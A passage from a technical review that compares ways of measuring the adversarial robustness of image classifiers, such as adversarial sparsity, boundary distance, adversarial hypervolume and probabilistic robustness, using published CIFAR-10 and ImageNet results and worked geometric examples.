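2. A random direction u is nearly perpendicular to w, so the angle between them is π/2, give or take about 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 image.
3. The shortest turn from u to the edge of the cap is the difference between these two angles, which averages π/2 − arccos(γ/ε).

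This difference equals arcsin(γ/ε), so in this case sparsity restates the boundary distance. When ε is much larger than γ it is close to γ/ε, and doubling the budget halves it. (At very large budgets, many random directions already lie inside the cap and the formula needs a small correction.)

Extra boundaries change the result only slightly. Suppose ten flat boundaries, all at distance γ, have worst directions perpendicular to one another. The search then turns towards the one nearest to u. The largest of ten independent standard normal numbers averages 1.54, so the nearest worst direction is closer to u than a typical one by about 1.54 × 0.018, or 0.03 radians. With a thousand boundaries, the difference is about 0.06 radians. The table gives the resulting sparsity for a CIFAR-10 image.

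| Budget ε | One flat boundary | Ten | A thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2γ | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5γ | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 10γ | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 20γ | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

At 5γ, having ten boundaries instead of one makes the successful set ten times as large but lowers sparsity only from 0.20 to 0.17. A single boundary that was 14% closer would lower sparsity by the same amount. At this budget β is 1.37 radians, so the width of the cap accounts for nearly all of the drop in sparsity from 1.57 to 0.20. The assumption of equal radii therefore leaves out the quantity that affects sparsity most.

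### A rough check against measured distances

The share of images that Paiton and colleagues could attack successfully at each budget can be used to test the arcsin(γ/ε) formula on real networks. These shares give the proportion of boundary distances that are below 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.25, and from 0.25 to 0.5. If the distances are spread evenly within each range, and only images successfully attacked at a budget of 0.5 are counted, arcsin(γ/0.5) averages 0.25 for the ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and 0.61 for the adversarially trained one.

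Olivier and Raj measured a sparsity of 0.18 for a ResNet-18 trained ordinarily without random cropping of the training images, 0.23 for one trained ordinarily with cropping, and 0.55 for one trained adversarially. Boundary distance alone thus reproduces most of the difference in sparsity between ordinary and adversarial training.

The test is coarse because the predictions could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.40 for ordinary training and from 0.35 to 1.06 for adversarial training, depending on where the distances fall within each range. The networks also differ. MadryLab's *robustness*, the software library that supplied the ResNet-50 networks, lists their accuracy under PGD on the whole CIFAR-10 test set, but only at more widely spaced budgets. The same calculation with those figures gives 0.30 for ordinary training and 0.63 for adversarial training.

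These predictions are all slightly above the measured sparsities. Extra boundaries and curvature would produce this gap, but so could the width of the ranges or the difference between the networks. A better test would measure γ and sparsity on the same inputs. If sparsity were always close to arcsin(γ/ε), there would be little reason to compute it separately. Inputs with sparsity far below that value would be more interesting, because they must have more successful directions than one flat boundary can explain.

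### When sparsity adds something

Sparsity carries more information when the boundary stays close in many directions at once. Suppose the boundary curves around the input so that it lies at distance γ in every direction of an m-dimensional subspace, and that movement outside the subspace has no effect. A random direction has a component of about √(m/d) in the subspace, and the search can turn that component to its full advantage. Sparsity is then about

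arcsin(γ/ε) − arcsin(√(m/d)),

or zero if the second term is larger. With 50 dimensions out of 3,072, the second term is 0.13. At 5γ, sparsity falls from 0.20 to 0.07, much further than with a thousand separate flat boundaries.

CIFAR-10 networks have some of this structure. For example, Paiton and colleagues measured an average boundary distance of 0.093 for one image in a 50-dimensional subspace. At a budget of 0.5, a flat boundary at that distance would give a sparsity of 0.19, while one that curved around the image in all 50 dimensions would give 0.06.

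The second figure is probably too low for a real network. It is based on the assumption that movement outside the subspace never takes the image back to the correct class, so random noise of length 0.73 would change the label about half the time. Paiton and colleagues found that boundaries near images bend away on average in the ordinarily trained network, which makes that assumption doubtful. The true value for such an image could be anywhere between the two figures.

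The number of boundaries also matters more at large budgets. At 20γ, ten flat boundaries more than halve sparsity, and with a thousand boundaries, most random directions succeed. When random directions succeed that often, plain sampling can measure the share of successful directions directly and with much less computation.

### A weak attack overstates sparsity

Like robust accuracy, measured sparsity depends on the strength of the attack. When PGD misses a successful perturbation, the error can only make the measured angle too large, so the model looks more robust than it is.

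The binary search makes this worse because it assumes that an attack which fails within one cap would also fail within every smaller cap around the same direction. That is true of a perfect attack, since the larger cap contains the smaller one, but a real attack can fail in the larger cap and succeed in the smaller one. Shirian and colleagues, for example, found that an l1 attack was more successful under a tighter limit.

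If PGD misses an adversarial example that exists, the search can't correct the error, because it never returns to smaller angles. Suppose the true sparsity of an input is 0.2, but PGD wrongly fails at the first step, π/2, for 5% of the random directions. Those directions get values of at least 1.57, which raises the average by about 0.07. That is more than fifteen times the ±0.004 margin, which accounts only for error from the random choice of directions.

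Gradient masking could cause larger errors. Liu and Wei found that attacks computed with different random draws of a diffusion purifier had a mean cosine of only 0.08. Suppose the boundary is flat, the budget is 15γ, and the direction the constrained attack aims for has a cosine of 0.08 with the boundary's normal. The attack would still find an adversarial example, but only after turning 0.99 radians away from u, when 0.07 would have been enough. With a budget of 5γ, it would find none at any angle, and the tester would wrongly exclude the input as robust.

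When a defence processed the image before classifying it, Olivier and Raj took the precaution of using a differentiable version of JPEG compression, or approximate gradients for steps that have no useful ones. But they measured sparsity with 20-step PGD, not with the stronger attacks they used to measure the robust accuracy of adversarially trained models. Repeating the measurement with more steps and several random starts is one way to check a sparsity figure. If the value drops, the original attack was too weak. Retesting a sample of directions at smaller angles after the binary search has finished would catch some of the false failures.

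## What did measuring coverage show that robust accuracy does not?

Olivier and Raj measured adversarial sparsity on three groups of CIFAR-10 classifiers. Sparsity is how far an attack must stray from a random direction before it succeeds. The first group used adversarial training, the second used defences that attackers had already broken, and the third used ordinary training with various data augmentations. The perturbation budgets were 0.5 for l2 and 8/255 for l-infinity. For each classifier, they averaged sparsity over the first 1,000 test images that an attack could break.

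These results are from 2023, and defences have improved since. The highest robust accuracies in the study were 82.3% under l2 and 65.8% under l-infinity. In April 2026, the best l-infinity score on RobustBench was 73.7%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked the network with that score first in June. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 75.0% under l-infinity and 86.1% under l2 for a vision transformer.

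*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists an l2 record of 87.3%, held by a network with an add-on called MeanSparse. That figure may be too high, because under l-infinity the best MeanSparse network scores 75.3% against AutoAttack but only 73.1% against an attack that approximates gradients through the add-on.

### Adversarially trained models

The table shows some of the networks in the first group. Sparsity is an angle in radians under l2 and a number of coordinates under l-infinity.

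| Network and training | l2 robust accuracy | l2 sparsity | l-infinity robust accuracy | l-infinity sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, undefended | 0% | 0.180 | 0% | 56.8 |
| ResNet-18, one-step PGD | 62.1% | 0.559 | 40.1% | 229 |
| ResNet-18, ten-step PGD | 67.3% | 0.553 | 47.2% | 277 |
| WideResNet-70-16, no external data | 80.4% | 0.545 | 65.8% | 202 |
| WideResNet-70-16, external data | 82.3% | 0.581 | 62.9% | 213 |

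Adversarial training raised sparsity a lot. The 11 defended networks tested under l2 had sparsity between 0.515 and 0.590, and the 11 tested under l-infinity had sparsity between 202 and 277.

Among the defended networks, though, higher robust accuracy did not go with higher sparsity. The correlation between the two is 0.19 under l2 and −0.76 under l-infinity. Olivier and Raj think that improvements in adversarial training mostly protect the images that only a few perturbations could break. Those images then drop out of the average sparsity, which lowers it.

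The averages cover different images. If only correctly classified images count, finding 1,000 breakable ones takes about the first 1,140 test images for the undefended network and about 7,400 for the network with 82.3% robust accuracy.

Olivier and Raj offer some indirect support for their explanation. They used an image's sparsity on the undefended network to predict whether an adversarially trained network would classify it correctly, and report 67% precision at the threshold where both error rates are equal. But their ten-step ResNet-18 withstands l2 attacks on 67% of images. If "precision" has its usual meaning and they were predicting success under attack, predicting that every image is safe would be just as precise. If they mean that 67% of the predictions were right, sparsity is moderately linked to correct classification.

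The inverse relationship under l-infinity may also be weaker than it looks. Olivier and Raj report a robust accuracy of 57.5% for two networks that RobustBench lists at 61.6% and 62.5%. They used only two of the four attacks in AutoAttack, while the leaderboard uses all four, so their figures should be at least as high on the same images. The figures are lower probably because they tested a small sample. For the eight of their 11 networks that appear on the leaderboard, the correlation between sparsity and robust accuracy is −0.80 with the paper's accuracies but only −0.35 with the leaderboard's. Much of the remaining pattern comes from two ResNet-18s they trained themselves, which have the highest sparsities and low robust accuracy.

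### Boundary distance is enough to explain the l2 results

With a single flat boundary, l2 sparsity is about arcsin(γ/ε). Suppose that the boundary distances of the breakable images lie evenly between 0 and ε. The average sparsity is then the integral of arcsin(s) from s = 0 to s = 1, which is

π/2 − 1 ≈ 0.571.

This is close to the average of the 11 measured values, 0.549.

The same calculation explains why robust accuracy has so little effect on sparsity. Suppose one network's boundary distances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and another's are twice as large, spread evenly between 0 and 2. At a budget of 0.5, an attack can break half of the images on the first network and a quarter on the second. In both cases the breakable images have distances spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so both networks have a sparsity of 0.571.

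An even spread is fairly realistic. When Paiton and colleagues tested an adversarially trained network, the share of images on which attacks could fool it rose almost in proportion to the budget, up to 0.5.

The l2 results don't clearly show that adversarial training affects coverage other than by moving the boundary farther away, but they don't rule it out. With evenly spread distances, the choice of 1,000 images makes each average uncertain by about ±0.023. Many of the differences between robust networks could be due to chance, but the gap between 0.515 and 0.590 is probably too large for that.

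### The l-infinity results are harder to explain

Under l-infinity, a flat boundary gives a sparsity of about dγ∞/ε, where γ∞ is the l-infinity distance to the boundary. If the distances for the breakable images are spread evenly between 0 and ε, the average sparsity should be about d/2, which is 1,536 for d = 3,072. The measured values, 202 to 277, are less than a fifth of that.

The gap is even larger for the undefended network. Liu and Wei could break roughly half of CIFAR-10 images at a fifth of the l-infinity budget, which suggests a sparsity of around 600 for a typical image, but Olivier and Raj measured 56.8.

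A weak attack can't explain the gap, because it would make sparsity too high. Part of the gap could come from how the program counts coordinates. If it treated the three colour values of a pixel as one coordinate, the maximum would be 1,024 instead of 3,072. But the predictions would still be about 512 for the robust networks and 200 for the undefended one.

Random noise may matter more. Each coordinate that an l-infinity search is not allowed to alter keeps a random change of 8/255. Sutton and colleagues found that random noise makes real CIFAR-10 networks misclassify far more often than it would if the decision boundary were flat, in which case the noise would be almost harmless. The noise could therefore account for much of the attack's success, at least on the undefended network.

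If the measurements are right, many more corners succeed than we would expect from γ∞ alone. This is the study's best candidate for a finding that requires a coverage measure. Measuring γ∞ and sparsity on the same images would show whether it is one.

### Defences with zero robust accuracy

The second group paired the undefended ResNet-18 with defences that clean the image before it reaches the network. JPEG compression discards fine detail, feature squeezing stores colours with fewer bits, and spatial smoothing replaces each pixel value with one typical of its neighbours. All of these defences have zero robust accuracy at the usual budgets.

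Olivier and Raj proposed using sparsity to test whether such defences help at all. A partly effective defence should raise sparsity even if robust accuracy stays at zero, while one that only hides the gradient should raise neither.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | l2 sparsity | l-infinity sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 0.180 | 56.8 |
| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 0.161 | 80.9 |
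| Feature squeezing | 87.8% | 0.178 | 60.1 |
| Spatial smoothing | 74.0% | 0.147 | 77.7 |
| Squeezing and smoothing | 74.5% | 0.174 | 86.6 |

JPEG compression and spatial smoothing raised l-infinity sparsity by 24.1 and 20.9 coordinates. (These figures are from the paper's table, but its text gives 20.9 and 18.7.) Feature squeezing alone raised it by 3.3, which is within the sampling error, but added 8.9 when combined with smoothing. None of the defences raised l2 sparsity, and JPEG compression and smoothing lowered it slightly.

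The sparsity gains from JPEG compression and smoothing are too large to come only from a change in which images were averaged. Both defences made the network misclassify more clean images, and the average excludes those images. If the lost images were the easiest to attack, the average would rise even if the defence did nothing for the rest. But even if every lost image had a sparsity of zero, losing them would raise the average only from 56.8 to about 65 for JPEG compression and 68 for smoothing.

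Gradient masking is a more serious worry. It weakens the attack, which makes sparsity look higher than it is, whereas the proposed test assumes that masking leaves sparsity unchanged. Olivier and Raj reduced this risk by giving PGD usable gradients through each defence. The l2 results also count against masking, since it would probably have raised l2 sparsity too. Still, a stronger attack could shrink the l-infinity gains.

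Noise in the l-infinity search may explain why cleaning the image helps under that norm but not under l2. Compression and smoothing remove some of the random changes that the attack benefits from but can't control. The l2 search uses perturbations less than a third as long, so noise matters less there. If this explanation is correct, the defences protect against partly random attacks but do little against an attacker who controls every pixel. Boundary distance would not reveal this protection, because it depends only on the best perturbation.

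*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024) later tested the same three defences in front of a WideResNet-28-10 and found a different result. Adversarial hypervolume, the measure it used, averages the correct class's lead under attack across budgets from zero to ε, counting a lost lead as zero. Under l2 attacks, only spatial smoothing raised the hypervolume, from 0.169 to 0.203. Under l-infinity attacks, all three defences lowered it.

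This does not refute the sparsity results, since hypervolume depends on the strongest perturbation at each size, not on how many perturbations succeed. Some of the numbers are also hard to believe. Behind JPEG compression, 3.2% of images survived the full l-infinity attack, so they should have kept a lead at every smaller budget. Yet the average hypervolume was only 0.0001. For both figures to be right, the surviving images would need an average lead of at most about 0.003 on a scale up to 1. Guo and colleagues do show that the case for partly effective defences rests on one study and one network.

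### Data augmentation without adversarial training

Data augmentation alters the training images to make them more varied. Olivier and Raj tested several methods on ResNet-18 with ordinary training. Cutout blanks out part of an image, Mixup blends two images, Cutmix pastes a patch of one image into another, and RICAP assembles an image from pieces of four others. They applied each method to either all or half of the training images, and every resulting network had a robust accuracy of zero.

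| Augmentation | l2 sparsity, all images | l2 sparsity, half | l-infinity sparsity, all images | l-infinity sparsity, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.180 | – | 56.8 | – |
| Cropping and resizing | 0.225 | – | 64.0 | – |
| Cutout | 0.225 | 0.225 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| Cutmix | 0.185 | 0.202 | 50.8 | 57.0 |
| Mixup | 0.157 | 0.202 | 71.1 | 69.4 |
| RICAP | 0.272 | 0.253 | 105 | 83.6 |

Olivier and Raj conclude that every method except Cutmix increased sparsity under both norms. But their table shows that Mixup on all images lowered l2 sparsity from 0.180 to 0.157.

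Cropping is so common that it is a fairer baseline than no augmentation. RICAP was the only augmentation that improved l2 sparsity over cropping. It also had by far the highest l-infinity sparsity of the augmentations, but still less than half that of one-step adversarial training.

Under l2, this finding probably does not need a measure of coverage. If the boundaries are flat, an increase from 0.180 to 0.272 corresponds to a typical boundary distance of about 0.13 instead of 0.09. Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5 is zero for both networks because both distances are far below that budget. The full curve of robust accuracy against budget, which Scionis and colleagues recommend, should separate the two networks at budgets around 0.1.

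RICAP, Mixup and Cutmix may also make PGD a weaker attack. They train on mixed labels, such as 60% cat and 40% dog, which changes how confident the network becomes and could make its gradients less useful for finding adversarial examples. Repeating the RICAP measurement with a stronger attack would show how much of the gain is real.

Earlier work that Olivier and Raj cite found the opposite ranking among adversarially trained networks, with Cutmix the best augmentation and RICAP the worst. Olivier and Raj suggest that RICAP interferes with adversarial training and that a combination without this interference could outperform Cutmix, but they did not test one. When they trained networks with ten-step PGD, removing augmentation lowered l2 robust accuracy from 67.3% to 60.2% but sparsity only from 0.553 to 0.532. This again fits the calculation in which sparsity hardly depends on how many images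 remain breakable.

### What happens as the budget grows?

Olivier and Raj also plotted robust accuracy and sparsity against the l2 budget. For an undefended ResNet-18, robust accuracy dropped to zero at a small budget, while sparsity declined slowly towards zero. Sparsity could therefore distinguish networks even at budgets where all of them had zero or nearly zero robust accuracy. At large budgets, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had more than five times the sparsity of the undefended one. Olivier and Raj conclude that adversarial training at one budget also helps at much larger ones.

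The conclusion is sound, but boundary distance would also support it. At large budgets, sparsity is close to γ/ε, so the ratio of two networks' sparsities is close to the ratio of their average boundary distances. Paiton and colleagues found boundary distances about eight times as large in their adversarially trained ResNet-50 as in the ordinary one.

At a budget of 0.5, the ratio of sparsities is only about three. The adversarially trained network's average leaves out images that are still robust at 0.5, which have the largest boundary distances. At large budgets, almost every image has an adversarial example, so both averages cover nearly the same images. This makes sparsity comparisons fairer at large budgets than at the usual one.

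The curve for the adversarially trained network also has a small local peak at 0.5, the budget used in training. Olivier and Raj attribute this peak to directions that succeed just below the training budget but lead back to the correct class before reaching it. Their l-infinity curves look much the same.

A similar peak could arise because the set of images in the average changes with the budget. As the budget ε rises, more images become breakable. Each new image enters the average with a sparsity close to the maximum of 1.57, because its boundary distance is only just below ε. If many images have distances just under 0.5, the average can rise before it falls.

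The figures from Paiton and colleagues suggest that this effect is large enough to matter. Assuming flat boundaries, with distances spread evenly between the budgets they report, the average sparsity of their adversarially trained network would be:

| l2 budget | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted sparsity | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The prediction rises and then falls even though no ray ever returns to the correct class. It is too coarse to locate the peak exactly, and a sharp peak at the training budget would still favour Olivier and Raj's explanation. If the peak disappears when the same images are used at every budget, the change in images caused it. If it disappears when a direction counts as successful at any distance up to ε, it came from rays that return to the correct class.

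### ImageNet, vision transformers and later use

Olivier and Raj repeated the l2 measurement on ImageNet with a budget of 1. An undefended ResNet-50 had a sparsity of 0.194. With adversarial training, a ResNet-50 had a sparsity of 0.415 and a robust accuracy of 53.4%, while a ResNet-18 had a sparsity of 0.426 and a robust accuracy of 39.5%. Adversarial training again raised sparsity, but the more robust of the two defended networks again did not have higher sparsity.

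Both values are well below 0.571. Either the breakable images lie closer to the boundary than they would if they were evenly spread, or more directions succeed than a flat boundary allows. Both networks were trained against l-infinity attacks, so their l2 boundary distances could well follow a different pattern from those of the CIFAR-10 networks.

They also measured a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, after adapting it to CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was zero and its l2 sparsity was 0.183, compared with 0.225 for the ResNet-18 trained with cropping. The transformer's sparsity was closer to that of the ResNet-18 without augmentation, so if anything it was slightly easier to attack than a comparably trained ResNet-18. They nevertheless describe its sparsity as almost equal to that of a ResNet-18 with augmentation, and take this as evidence against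 earlier claims that transformers are more robust.

Some later work has used sparsity to check new training methods. In *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, You and Lee (2025) studied fast adversarial training, which saves time by using one-step attacks, and replaced the usual loss with an upper bound on it that also penalises large changes in the network's logits. Networks trained with the new loss had higher l-infinity sparsity at every budget they tested, from 4/255 to 16/255.

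Robust accuracy also improved, so the inverse relationship among the 2023 networks is not a general rule. Smaller changes in the logits can explain the higher sparsity, because a perturbation must then be larger to reach the boundary, and sparsity rises with boundary distance. You and Lee attribute the improvement to a smoother loss around each image, which fits this explanation.

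## How does coverage compare with other measures of robustness?

Measuring adversarial sparsity takes about 20,000 gradient calculations per image, so it should reveal something that measures needing less computation miss. Three hypothetical models with flat boundaries, tested on the same CIFAR-10 image with an l2 budget of 0.5, illustrate the comparison.

- Model A has one boundary, 0.1 from the image.
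- Model B has one boundary, 0.4 from the image.
- Model C has ten boundaries, each 0.4 from the image, and their worst directions are perpendicular to one another.

An attack within the budget can fool A, B and C, so all three score zero for robust accuracy. But fooling B takes a perturbation four times as large as fooling A does, and C's share of successful directions is ten times B's.

### The full curve of robust accuracy

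Boundary distance distinguishes A from B and C, but not B from C. For a whole test set, the curve of robust accuracy against perturbation budget contains the same information.

Drawing the curve requires minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The best attack varies by image, so Scionis and colleagues run several and keep the smallest perturbation found. They measure computation in queries, where one query is a forward or backward pass through the network. To divide a fixed number of queries among the attacks, they start with an empty ensemble and repeatedly make the addition that improves the estimate most per extra query. They built ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image using 17 published defences, then tested the ensembles on 13 others.

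With 12,000 queries, the ensembles estimated the curve at least as tightly as AutoAttack for all 13 defences under l1, 12 under l2 and 10 under l-infinity. When compared only at the usual l-infinity budget, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 percentage points. AutoAttack used about 200 to 7,000 queries per image, depending on the defence. A sparsity measurement uses about 40,000, counted the same way.

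The curve of robust accuracy against budget matters because the ranking of defences can change with the budget. At an l2 budget of 0.5, one CIFAR-10 network trained against l-infinity attacks kept 70.3% robust accuracy, while another trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together kept 58.9%. At larger budgets, the second network has the higher robust accuracy. Scionis and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank 20 CIFAR-10 defences at a range of l2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places.

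They propose the Defense Optimality Index to rank defences without choosing a budget. It divides the area under a defence's curve by the area for an imaginary model that matches whichever defence is best on each image. If misclassified images count as zero, the area under the curve equals the average distance to the boundary, so the index is a defence's average distance as a share of the best available. The two networks above score 59.5% and 60.4% under l2, despite the gap of 11 points at the usual budget.

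The curve is worth looking at as well as the index, because the area gives a large, visible perturbation as much weight as a small one, and a defender may care only about small ones. Users must also still choose a norm, and that choice can change the ranking considerably. The defence with the highest index under l-infinity came 16th of 20 under l2. Every attack in the pool follows gradients, so the method can overstate the robustness of a defence that masks them, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge.

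### Adding the model's confidence

Guo and colleagues compute adversarial hypervolume, the correct class's average lead under attack, by running a 20-step attack at each of ten evenly spaced budgets up to ε. The lead is a difference in probability, so it depends on the network's confidence. The attacks take 200 gradient calculations per image, a hundredth as many as measuring sparsity takes.

Suppose the lead in the three invented models falls steadily from 1 at the image to 0 at the boundary. The average lead is then half of γ/ε, or 0.10 for A and 0.40 for B and C. (The program uses the height at the far end of each interval, so with ten budgets it would report 0.05 and 0.35.) If the lead instead stays near 1 until just before the boundary, the values double to 0.20 and 0.80. The same perturbations succeed in both cases. The values differ only because the model's confidence differs, and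 rescaling the logits is enough to change that confidence.

When Guo and colleagues removed synthetic images from a network's training data, its l-infinity robust accuracy fell from 54.7% to 40.8%, but its hypervolume rose from 0.46 to 0.56. They suggest that the network had become overconfident, and conclude that an evaluation needs both measures. Confidence may also explain why their ResNet-18 has a higher hypervolume than a published WideResNet (0.46 against 0.43) despite its lower robust accuracy (54.7% against 72.4%).

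They recommend hypervolume for choosing between models with nearly equal robust accuracy, such as two ResNet-18s that both scored 76.3% under l2 but had hypervolumes of 0.73 and 0.59. The model with the higher hypervolume may keep its boundaries further from the images on which an attack succeeds, or it may just be more confident. The curve of robust accuracy would show which explanation is right. Hypervolume is more useful where confidence matters, for example in a system that passes low-confidence cases to a person.

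### Robustness to most perturbations

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that no perturbation may succeed. An input is probabilistically robust if a random perturbation leaves it correctly labelled with probability at least 1 − ρ, where the tester chooses the tolerance ρ and the noise distribution. A model's score is the fraction of test images that pass.

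For a flat boundary, the cap formula shows that a tolerance of 1% is a weak requirement. On a CIFAR-10 image, random l2 noise of size 0.5 succeeds less than 1% of the time as long as γ is above 0.021, so being robust to 99% of perturbations of size 0.5 is the same as being robust to all perturbations of size 0.021. Models A, B and C all meet this requirement easily.

Robey and colleagues prove a result that rests on the same geometry. For two normally distributed classes and linear classifiers, the best error rate under probabilistic robustness exceeds the best ordinary error rate by an amount that shrinks like 1/√d for any fixed tolerance above zero, but doesn't shrink when the tolerance is exactly zero. This avoids the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, as they claim, but it does so because the requirement itself gets easier to meet as d grows.

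Their training method borrows conditional value at risk (CVaR) from finance, where it means the average loss in the worst share of outcomes:

1. Draw several random perturbations of each training image.
2. Find the level of loss that only a share ρ of them exceed.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the loss on the perturbations above that level.

With 20 draws and a tolerance of 10%, the network trains on the two worst draws. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, with noise drawn uniformly from the l-infinity cube of size 8/255. The last column is the third column divided by the first.

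| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Robust to 99% of noise, all images | Robust to 99% of noise, correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% | 84% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% | 98% |
| CVaR | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% | 94% |

Robey and colleagues report the results in the third column, where their method does best. The second column shows that their method offers no protection against an attacker. If we count only correctly classified images, adversarial training also does better on noise.

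### Does adversarial training also protect against noise?

The answer depends largely on which of those two columns is used. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models, seven datasets and ten architectures. They conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and usually by more than methods designed to improve it.

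They score only images that the model classifies correctly before any noise since, they argue, a model that stays wrong under noise isn't robust in any useful sense. They describe the inclusion of misclassified images in the earlier code as a potential inconsistency. But the scores that Robey and colleagues published never exceed clean accuracy, so misclassified images evidently counted as failures there. Both conventions are coherent, though counting misclassified images as failures also lowers a model's score for its errors on clean images.

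The next table shows ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 for l-infinity noise of size 0.03 (close to 8/255). The fourth column multiplies the third by clean accuracy to estimate the corresponding share of all images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Robust to 99% of noise, correctly classified images | Robust to 99% of noise, all images | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
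| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85% | 3 |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 98.1% | 86% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 85% | 160 |

When errors are counted over all images, plain training on random noise does best and PGD training does worse than no defence. PGD training prevents errors caused by noise, but the resulting model makes 11 more errors per hundred clean images.

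With noise four times as large, at a size of 0.12, average accuracy over all images and draws would be about 45% for ordinary training, 66% for noise training and 80% for PGD training. PGD training overtakes noise training at a noise size somewhere between 0.08 and 0.1. So adversarial training does protect against noise, but whether it is worth the lost accuracy depends on how much noise the system will meet.

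Boundary distance explains why adversarial training improves robustness to random noise, while training on noise does little for adversarial robustness. Adversarial training moves the boundary away from the image, which makes random noise less likely to cross it. Training on noise needs to move the boundary only a very short way before nearly all the noise stops causing errors, and moving it further would then barely reduce the training loss.

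Zhang and colleagues also give reasons to doubt CVaR training as a defence. It took twice as long as PGD training, although Robey and colleagues had claimed it needed considerably less computation. The trained model's accuracy was 33% under 20-step PGD but zero under another 20-step gradient attack, a pattern typical of gradient masking. In the method's favour, accuracy under noise was only 4 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 11 for PGD training.

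AT-PR comes closest to using coverage in training. It runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest wholly misclassified neighbourhood. KL-PGD changes only the loss that PGD uses to find adversarial examples, and it did about as well in a sixth of the time, which suggests that looking for wide adversarial regions adds little.

Zhang and colleagues cautiously suggest that separate training for probabilistic robustness may be unnecessary. For light noise, the all-images column points the other way.

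### What random draws miss

Even 700,000 random draws have about an even chance of missing a region that covers one perturbation in a million.

Rossolini compared attacks with random search on ResNet-50, using CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. Random search tried up to 700,000 random l-infinity perturbations per image, and an image counted as broken if at least one succeeded. Random search still broke far fewer images than attacks did, except at large budgets, where it caught up.

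Finding a success by random draws is difficult because an image has so many coordinates. For a flat boundary, Sutton and colleagues proved an upper limit on the chance that a draw succeeds. For model A, the limit falls by 4% for every two coordinates, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. Under this limit, the chance that 700,000 draws find even one success is below one in 10^21.

Random perturbations miss more vulnerable images when the images are larger. Sutton and colleagues drew random perturbations up to ten times the size of a successful attack. These caused errors on 41% of vulnerable CIFAR-10 images in the median problem, but on only 2.5% of vulnerable ImageNet photographs for a ResNet-50. The networks and the number of classes also differed, so dimension may not be the whole cause. They also found that training on large random noise barely lowered vulnerability to attacks and reduced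 accuracy considerably.

Random noise keeps finding errors at a steady rate if the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. But sampling fails when the classifier's margin is small enough for an attacker to cross and large compared with a typical component of the noise.

### Estimating very rare failures

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, estimate shares that are too small for plain sampling. They use importance sampling, which for normally distributed noise of equal strength in every direction works like this:

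1. Find the most likely failing perturbation, which is the one that leads to the nearest misclassified point.
2. Draw noise centred on that point instead of on the clean input.
3. Weight each failure by how probable it was under the original noise relative to the new noise, and average over all the draws.

For model A with normal noise of typical length 0.5, the boundary is 11 standard deviations away and the true share of draws that fail is about 7 × 10^-29. After the shift, half of the draws fail, and about 1,300 draws are enough to estimate the true share with a standard error of 10%.

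The drawback is that the first step requires the boundary distance and the worst direction. If the boundary is flat, these already determine the share that fails, and sampling adds no information. Sampling becomes informative when the boundary curves, because it then measures how much of the space around the nearest failure also fails.

Each separate failing region also needs its own centre. If the tester of model C found one boundary and missed the other nine, the estimate would be ten times too small, with no sign of a problem. Bai and colleagues avoid this by solving an exact optimisation problem to find the nearest failure, cutting away everything beyond it, and repeating until nothing is left. They prove that the resulting estimate is efficient for ReLU networks and random forests, but they demonstrate it on a small classification task, and such an exact search would be very slow on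 a large image network. A tester could use a minimum-norm attack instead, but would lose the guarantee.

Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, which reaches a rare failure through a chain of more common events and needs no centres. If each round keeps a tenth of the perturbations, model B takes about 684 rounds and model C about 683.

### The three models side by side

| Measure | A | B | C | Which models it tells apart |
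|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Boundary distance | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | A from B and C |
| Hypervolume, if the lead falls steadily | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | A from B and C |
| Robust to 99% of noise | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Expected result of 700,000 random draws | No failures | No failures | No failures | None |
| Share of successful directions | 2 × 10^-29 | 5 × 10^-684 | 5 × 10^-683 | All three, with a rare-event method |
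| Adversarial sparsity (radians) | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.90 | A from B and C, and B from C only just |
| Perpendicular successful directions | 25 | 1 | 10 | All three |

Sparsity differs between B and C, but a single boundary at 0.39 would give the same value as C's ten boundaries at 0.4. To detect the extra boundaries, a tester would also need to know γ and have an attack strong enough to reliably measure a difference of 0.03.

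The count of perpendicular directions separates B from C most clearly, but it doesn't show whether the directions come from one cap or several. A's 25 directions come from one wide cap, while C's ten come from ten separate caps. A's share of successful directions is more than 10^650 times C's, but its count is only two and a half times as high.

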